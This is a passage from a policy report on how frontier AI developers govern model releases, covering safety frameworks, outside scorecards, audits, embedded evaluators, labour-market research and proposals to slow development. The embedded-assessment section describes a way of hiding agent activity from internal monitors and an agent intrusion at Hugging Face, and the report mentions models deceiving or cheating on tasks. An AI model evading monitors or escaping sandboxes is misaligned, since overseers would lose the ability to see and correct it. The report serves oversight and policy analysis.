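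Elsewhere, the framework requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment, so it is unclear whether the director can approve a release alone. The director also works under the chief AI officer, who controls the money, staff and computing power for the director's work. This may make it hard for the director to resist a release that the chief AI officer wants.

Meta's framework covers catastrophic harm from chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and leaves other risks to the company's wider governance programme. Meta says its previous framework covered only outcomes that were a "direct result" of developing or releasing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the previous framework's main threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Two developers with equally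 dangerous models could each have argued that theirs was not unique. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, which makes that argument harder to make.

Every new launch at Meta, including ordinary products, must also pass a risk review. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta was automating its reviews of product risks. Meta's 2026 framework keeps the launch review mandatory, but its description of the review doesn't specify whether people or software carry it out. This could affect whether the review considers harms beyond Meta's own products, because an automated check may miss harms that aren't on its checklist but that a person could raise.

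Microsoft reviews far more uses and products than models. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it carried out more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Sensitive uses are those with a high impact or higher risk, for example in healthcare. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved agents, and about 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers. A year earlier, Microsoft also reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

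When reviewers assess a specific use, they can consider people whom a test of the model would miss, such as patients at a hospital that buys the system. But each review covers only one case. If 100 customers each used an approved system to replace ten workers, reviewers would see the total loss of 1,000 jobs only if someone added the cases together.

Microsoft has separate rules for its most capable models in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares a title with OpenAI's document for regulators. Under this framework, Microsoft tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons. A model with high or critical risk needs further review. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting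 Framework*, where companies describe their own practices. Microsoft says responsibility starts with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and passes down through senior leaders. Microsoft and OpenAI once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, but it is unclear whether that board still reviews releases.

xAI's framework of August 2025 leaves the company a great deal of discretion. It states that xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues found its procedure for release decisions vague. A draft from February 2025 had set specific capability thresholds and promised outside tests of safeguards, but the final version contained neither. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. It did so without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although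 it had committed to sharing such results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have staff or procedures that the reviewers did not see.

### How outsiders score governance

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company scores 0% if its framework does not mention the practice and 100% if the commitment is exemplary.

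Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within it, decision-making counts for 25%, while advice and challenge, audit, and oversight count for 20% each. Culture counts for 10% and transparency for 5%. A board committee that oversees risk decisions counts for half the oversight score, or 10% of the governance score and 2.5% of the total.

The table gives SaferAI's results for the six developers described so far, with the Future of Life Institute's grades for comparison.

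| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | Institute's governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | D+ |
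| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | C- |

Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver had a clear board committee for risk. Anthropic received partial credit because its board gets safety reports but has no designated committee. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75%. Most of the missing practices therefore already exist at some developer, at least on paper. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a high governance score of 38%, which needs some caution because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

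The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on expert judgement. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and the survey, which five companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the 37 indicators. The institute published the average grades but kept individual grades confidential.

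Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the other covers the company's structure and mandate. The governance grade may therefore depend more on whether employees can safely report concerns than on who approves a model. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

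The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would stop a chief executive from accepting a risk that the group had rejected. But leadership appoints the group's members and could still replace those who kept rejecting risks. The change would work better if the board's safety committee chose the members or had to approve their removal.

A veto also would not change which topics the group covers, so its members would have no new duty to consider lost jobs or pressure on competitors.

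The institute recommended that Google DeepMind have an executive risk officer, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

### What published documents cannot show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can have better procedures than it publishes, or fail to follow the ones it publishes. They scored only the frameworks, not governance described elsewhere. Google DeepMind lost points because version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google has since named its Launch Review forum, but in a separate report that would not count under this method.

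The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that uses broader evidence, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%.

Scores are also a poor measure of how well a procedure works. A company can earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary skill. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its wide range of tests. The institute's evidence ended in June, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion. The grade did not measure whether OpenAI was monitoring all its tests, and public documents would not have shown whether it was.

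Some of the SaferAI scores are also out of date. They apply to Anthropic's 2025 policy and Meta's previous framework, and both companies have since rewritten their rules.

Neither scorecard directly measures whether a developer considers its effects on the wider system. Under one criterion, SaferAI gives companies credit for monitoring outside changes that could make their models more dangerous, such as falling costs for attackers, but this doesn't cover the companies' own effects on the world. The institute grades some current harms, including those from military use, but has no indicator for employment or for pressure on rivals. SaferAI comes closest when it marks Google DeepMind down for comparing its risk with competitors', a practice that can let standards slip across the industry.

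### Internal audit, compliance review and frontier auditing

An internal audit function is a team of employees who check other people's work and report to the board, which makes it harder for managers to hide an unwelcome finding. Gomez, Buick and colleagues proposed in 2025 that frontier developers set one up. Of the twelve companies SaferAI scored, Microsoft comes closest to having one. Its independent internal audit covers its framework, although it is unclear whether the auditors assess AI risks or only check procedures. Seven of the companies scored zero on this measure.

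An internal audit covers the developer's own organisation. An auditor could find that staff had skipped a test to match a rival's launch date, and so learn how competition affects the company. Finding out how the company's launches affect its rivals would be much harder, because that evidence is inside other firms.

In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a developer follows its own framework. G42 promised one every year, and Anthropic promised one roughly every year in its 2025 policy, but Anthropic's would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. A developer whose framework omits job losses could pass such a review without anyone considering them. But a reviewer could check rules about competitors, such as the conditions OpenAI must meet before it lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

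Frontier AI auditing goes further by using confidential evidence to test a developer's claims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues to give independent auditors privileged and secure access. The developer's claims determine what the auditors check, and they mostly concern its own models and safeguards. A developer could claim that releasing a model would not lead rivals to take fewer safety precautions, but an auditor would need evidence from those rivals to verify this.

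### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing comparable work. They usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets evaluators see problems they could not find by testing a model from outside, and that it can be safer than sending sensitive material over the internet.

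METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. They found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed within a day, left the activity of subagents, which agents launch to help with a task, entirely unmonitored. METR described the flaw in the setting as "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access is valuable, though it comes from one short pilot.

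The second assessment was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with AI's help, at a cost of roughly $400,000, but could not question the model involved. The transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI had earlier reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the intrusion. An evaluator with access to the live system could have compared the reported coverage with the tests that were running.

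By September 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had hosted embedded assessments. Amodei had committed Anthropic to a permanent external team with desks, company laptops and ongoing access, and Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Nadella and xAI's Elon Musk had expressed general support. Google and Meta had given METR non-public information for a broader report on risk, without hosting evaluators. It is unclear whether Anthropic's permanent team has begun work, or whether the four outside evaluators OpenAI later engaged have the access Altman promised.

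Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, a developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely embarrassing. OpenAI had much more control over the report on the July intrusion. It could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

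Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior safety employee first, and then to the board or another oversight body. They eventually want a route to government as well. They do not propose letting evaluators stop a model themselves.

Evaluators with permanent access to a developer may become less willing to criticise its staff after years of working alongside them, and may learn secrets that would help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic checks by the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Voluntary assessments also expose cooperative companies to bad publicity and legal trouble, while a company that refuses avoids both.

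### Whether the priority areas include the wider system

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to begin with three areas, all concerning a developer's own use of AI. The table's last column applies their proposals to external costs.

| Priority area | What evaluators would examine | Which harm to outsiders it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal agents | Whether monitors cover the agents' important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and alert someone in time | An intrusion that continues for days because nobody notices it |
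| Security controls and permissions | Whether agents can escape a sandbox or obtain credentials, data or computing power they do not need | An intrusion that begins with a faulty sandbox or an accidental internet connection |
| Model alignment | Whether models deceive people or cheat on tasks during training and use, and whether current methods will work on more capable models | Damage by a model that acts against its operators' intentions |

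These areas cover a type of external cost that most release reviews miss. Better monitoring or a properly sealed sandbox might have protected Hugging Face. But the evaluators would look for harm caused by one developer's models. They would not assess the combined effect of many models on employment or public information, or whether a launch made competitors hurry.

The choice is reasonable for a new kind of assessment. Charnock and colleagues picked areas that are urgent, practical to examine now and difficult to study from outside. Employment is easier to study from outside, because a researcher can learn more about job losses from wage records and employer surveys than from working inside Anthropic.

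Inside access would be more useful for studying competition. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later check whether developers keep any promises to limit the pace of AI development. If five developers agreed to such a limit, each would want proof that the other four were complying, and evaluators at all five could provide it. Each team would still examine one company's practices, but their combined findings could help sustain the agreement.

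An organisation with evaluators at several developers could also spot an error that a contractor repeated at more than one of them, if the organisation's confidentiality agreements let it compare what its evaluators had seen.

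## Employment, agent markets and public information

Anthropic and OpenAI employ economists to study how AI affects jobs, and researchers at Google DeepMind have examined what could go wrong when many AI agents trade with one another. The companies' published release procedures give this research no formal role. Developers know a lot about how people use chatbots for information, but much less about how that use changes what a whole population believes.

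### Anthropic's research on jobs

Anthropic's longest-running source is its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The company publishes the Index to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare for economic change (Anthropic, 2026). For the January report, Anthropic had Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, such as how complex a task was and how much autonomy the user gave Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

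In April, the company added a survey and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the usual American rate of job loss. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that one would lose their job above 60%. These are only expectations, and the sample is unusual, with about 30% of respondents working in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

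Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*. Total technical hiring rose over the same period, but it would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires the same.

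In November, Anthropic's economists published 66 interviews with staff at 58 customer firms. Only two firms had automated a whole role and dismissed someone as a result, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Nine firms had cut contractors, and ten had hired people because of AI. The firms were not a representative sample, but the interviews suggest that counting layoffs alone would miss most of AI's effect on employment.

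Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, did not yet see a significant effect from AI on the American labour market. A month earlier, Amodei, the company's chief executive, had argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future. But people reviewing a release would find little reason for concern if they relied on current employment data, and a great deal if they relied on Amodei's forecast.

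### OpenAI's research and the departures from its team

In *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's economists sorted 921 occupations into four groups, according to whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganise them, expand them or change them little. They started with whether AI can do a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks, then considered whether people remain essential and whether lower costs would increase demand. For example, if AI halved the time a lawyer needed to review a contract, and the lower price led clients to order three times as many reviews, lawyers would spend 50% more hours on contract review.

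Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that economists placed 18% of jobs in the group with the highest near-term automation risk. They ranked jobs by risk and did not predict that 18% would disappear.

A second project examines what people do with ChatGPT at work. OpenAI had ChatGPT classify more than 800,000 messages from American users. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. For instance, a salesperson might explore customer data that once went to an analyst. Those messages would show that the salesperson's job has grown, but not whether the analyst still has enough work.

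In November, OpenAI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that budgets for AI-related projects had grown.

Some former staff have questioned how freely OpenAI's economic research team can publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

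Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR, was one of those who left. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI has published some unwelcome findings since then, including the 18% figure, but outsiders cannot tell from published work what the company held back. In October 2026, it also released data on 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Outsiders can analyze this data themselves, though OpenAI still chooses what to release. The pressure on the team could grow if its findings could delay a launch, because a negative result would then harm the company more.

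### Stanford's measure of young workers' jobs

Stanford University researchers provide an independent measure using records from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

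Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. The exposed group therefore ended at 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 81% of the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as the other. The 19% is this shortfall, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. Most of the shortfall came from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

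Remote work, rather than AI, may explain why hiring of young workers has fallen in occupations that AI can help with. Many of these jobs can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and when they exclude technology firms. They add that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which would not be expected if remote work were the only cause. This is good evidence that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some differences appeared before generative AI was widespread, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. They describe their results as a pattern, not an estimate of what AI caused.

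### Markets of interacting agents

An AI agent that passes every test in isolation can still contribute to harm when it interacts with other agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading.

In a hypothetical market, ten agents from different developers hold the same share. The first sells if the price has fallen 3%, the second if it has fallen 4%, and so on up to 12%. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. When bad news lowers the price by 3%, the first agent sells, which triggers the second, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 13%. Each agent was only limiting its owner's losses, and a test of any one of them would have shown a sale that moved the price by one point.

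Agents can also collude without being told to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. It also describes how agents could combine their skills. For example, one agent might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, to produce a financial report that none could produce alone. Agents could complete a dangerous task in the same way, and a capability threshold applied to each agent separately might miss it.

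*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection. The last column of the table shows who would probably have to provide each one.

| Layer | Examples | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limited connections to outside systems, automatic pauses, charges for harm to others | The market's operator |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop the agent | The agent's developer |
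| Monitoring and oversight | Real-time tracking of risk across the market, trained human overseers | The operator or an independent body |
| Regulation | Liability for harm caused by groups of agents, insurance, international standards | Governments and insurers |

The automatic pauses work like those on a stock exchange. If trading between agents suddenly speeds up, the operator could first raise the cost of each transaction and then halt all non-essential activity. The charges would make an agent's owner pay for damage to others. For example, the owner of an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a high fee, because the text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

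Only the second layer resembles a developer's release review. The others require someone with authority over the whole market. A developer that acts alone may lose customers, because safety checks make its agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful developers charge more, but concede that the problem remains difficult. Cutting a market off from the real economy would contain a crash but also remove most of the market's value.

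The proposals concern large future networks of agents, and there is little practical experience with such networks. Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes a small experiment, Project Deal, in which Claude bought, sold and negotiated for employees in the company's San Francisco office. Because the experiment used only one developer's agents, it cannot show how they would behave with a competitor's.

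### What developers measure about public information

Persuasion tests usually measure whether a conversation changes one person's mind, so they can miss effects that are rare but reach many people across a population. If a model moved one user in 1,000 towards a false belief, a study of 500 people would probably find nobody affected, but 100 million users would include 100,000 who were. The problem would be worse if several popular models made the same mistake, because people who checked one against another would find that the models agreed.

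The large datasets that developers publish mostly describe how people use AI, not what they believe. Anthropic found in June that explanations are the most common thing people get from Claude outside its coding tool, at 17% of conversations, and that requests for news peak at 7 a.m. The same data show that some published text now takes little human effort. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that did so in Claude Code, the coding tool, contained a single human prompt. Anthropic cannot tell from these figures how many people read the articles or whether they were accurate.

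Anthropic's survey comes closer to measuring reliance. In it, 68% of respondents felt they learned more with AI, and people who handed whole tasks to Claude reported learning as much as everyone else. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic notes that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more. The survey also excluded infrequent users, so it cannot show how AI affects people who rarely use it but read its output.

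Google's manipulation threshold applies to one model at a time, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, so neither company's release review measures whether the public as a whole has become worse informed.

### Whether the findings reach release decisions

The Economic Index could not easily inform the release of the model it describes, because Anthropic samples conversations with models that people are already using. The January 2026 report covered November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and was published weeks after customers had started using that model. Such data could still help a developer forecast the effects of its next model.

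The June report does not mention release decisions, and neither Anthropic's safety policy nor OpenAI's framework lists job losses among its risks. The published reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and approving Gemini 3 Pro concern the models' own behaviour and capabilities. They do not include jobs, agent markets or public information, though executives may have discussed these in private.

### Whether release review should count these effects

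There is a good case for leaving employment out of safety review, because nobody can yet say how much any one model has changed it, and the answer may remain uncertain for years. Anthropic noted in March that economists still disagree about how industrial robots affected employment and how many jobs Chinese imports eliminated. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, thinks current data reveal very little about AI's effect on jobs in five or ten years. He still expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but thinks most of those affected will find new work.

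There is also no agreed threshold. If a developer promised to stop releasing models when Stanford's gap reached 20%, a rival's products or a change in education could push the gap past that level.

Even with perfect evidence, someone would have to weigh lost junior jobs against cheaper services and new kinds of work. Elected governments have a better claim to make that choice than a company's staff. Governments also control the main remedies, such as retraining and income support. Amodei has called on them to provide wage insurance and a universal basic income.

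These objections are stronger against a veto than against review in general. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a forecast of which occupations it would affect, then compare the forecast with payroll data a year later. This would not require proof of cause or an agreed threshold, and it would give governments the information while they could still act on it. The argument for leaving the decision to governments is also weaker when developers hold much of the relevant data. Early warning matters particularly for hiring, because laws that protect existing employees do not help people who are never hired.

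The case for excluding agent markets from safety review is weaker than the case for excluding employment. Before release, a developer could run a simulated market with and without its new agent and compare how often crashes or collusion occur. This would give much clearer evidence of cause than employment statistics can. But a realistic simulation would need other developers' newest agents, which those developers have little commercial reason to share before launch.

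## Competition between developers and the pace of development

When one developer releases a stronger model, it imposes an external cost on its rivals. A rival that spends another two months on safety tests now risks losing more customers, staff and investors.

### An invented example of a race

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build their next model slowly or fast. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

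Customers bring in $10 billion of profit in total. If both developers work at the same speed, each gets $5 billion. If only one goes fast, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Going fast also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both developers, for instance by destroying public trust in AI. The expected cost to each is $2 billion if one developer goes fast and $3 billion if both do. The second fast developer adds less to the expected cost because the dangers partly overlap.

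| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 6 by going fast and only 5 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and nothing by going slowly. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

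Developer A gives up $1 billion in profit by going slowly while developer B is also slow, and $2 billion once B speeds up.

If B speeds up and A does not, A loses 5 billion. Three billion of that comes from customers moving to B, which happens in any competitive market. The other two billion comes from the extra danger. The table leaves out the public, who would suffer from an accident without sharing the profits.

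### When the result changes

A large lead can remove a developer's reason to race. Suppose developer A is so far ahead of developer B that it keeps $8 billion of profit at either speed. A's payoff from going slowly is then $8 billion if B is slow and $6 billion if B is fast, compared with $6 billion and $5 billion from going fast. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this case.

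The result also depends on how dangerous the developers think speed is. If accidents cost each developer $4 billion when one was fast and $5 billion when both were, A would get $4 billion by going fast while its rival went slowly, less than the $5 billion it gets when both are slow. Each would go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same. Without that trust they might still race, because a slow developer facing a fast one would lose $2 billion.

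Repeated dealings also help keep both developers slow. Suppose B stays slow until A speeds up, then goes fast forever. By speeding up, A gains $1 billion in the first year and loses $3 billion in every later year. This threat works only if B can see what A is doing and A expects to face B again on similar terms. A developer that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has much less reason to fear the threat.

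An enforceable agreement could also remove the incentive to go fast. If going fast carried a $3 billion penalty, each developer would do better by going slowly, whatever the other did. But if inspectors caught only 30% of violations, the expected penalty would be $0.9 billion, and a developer would still gain by going fast while its rival went slowly.

### Calls to slow down, June to September 2026

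In June, Anthropic proposed that developers build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In a passage that Sloan quotes on his website, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

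In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* gives the number of staff as 1,134 (Constantin, 2026). The signatories said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). In that sentence, they ask for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

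In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

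His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace. But thezvi wrote in December that developers were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

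Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the time gained as safer operations, alignment, better testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

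Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay. But both developers in the invented example would also say they preferred a joint slowdown, and would still go fast without an agreement.

### A limit based on perplexity

An agreement to slow down development needs something the parties can measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he also published OpenAI's scores, although he recognised that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

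To calculate a score, researchers show the model text that it did not see in training. A model reads text in small units called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. At each step, the researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and then they average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions.

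The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column shows them as the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
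| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, set using perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He warned that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining, and that monitoring would probably not keep up.

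Perplexity has a serious weakness as a basis for limiting the pace of development, because it measures pretraining, while much of a model's ability comes from later stages. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

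Developers are also difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that Pachocki listed this problem without solving it. On 23 November, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from other developers.

### The two proposals of 30 November

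Eight days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan. Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. They would have to:

- assess the risks before they start training a model or using it internally
- submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders
- host embedded evaluators
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors
- meet higher safety standards before passing set levels of capability

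In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved.

The table draws on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* for Amodei's plan and on Constantin for OpenAI's.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
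|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, plus capability thresholds tied to safety | Successive capability thresholds, with perplexity as a suggested measure |
| First threshold | No figure | No figure |
| Who sets it | A qualified agency | Developers agree on it |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| If a developer breaks the rules | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | Not stated |

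Amodei's plan would change the incentives more, because a regulator could remove the advantage of moving fast. OpenAI's plan depends on developers trusting one another, at least until there is a way to check compliance. OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and the agency could extend the wait.

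### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic also acted alone in postponing pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

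Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival was not visibly slowing down.

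Gupta, citing CNBC, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind it. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that caution always costs a developer as much as the invented example assumes.

The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to build its own successors. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while six of the proposed legal waits would add 360 to 540. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

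### Who made these decisions

No internal review body appears to have a documented role in the 2026 proposals or in Anthropic's delay. Amodei wrote both of Anthropic's essays and announced the delay. At OpenAI, the chief scientist wrote the first proposal, and Altman and Brockman signed the second. The July letter came from employees.

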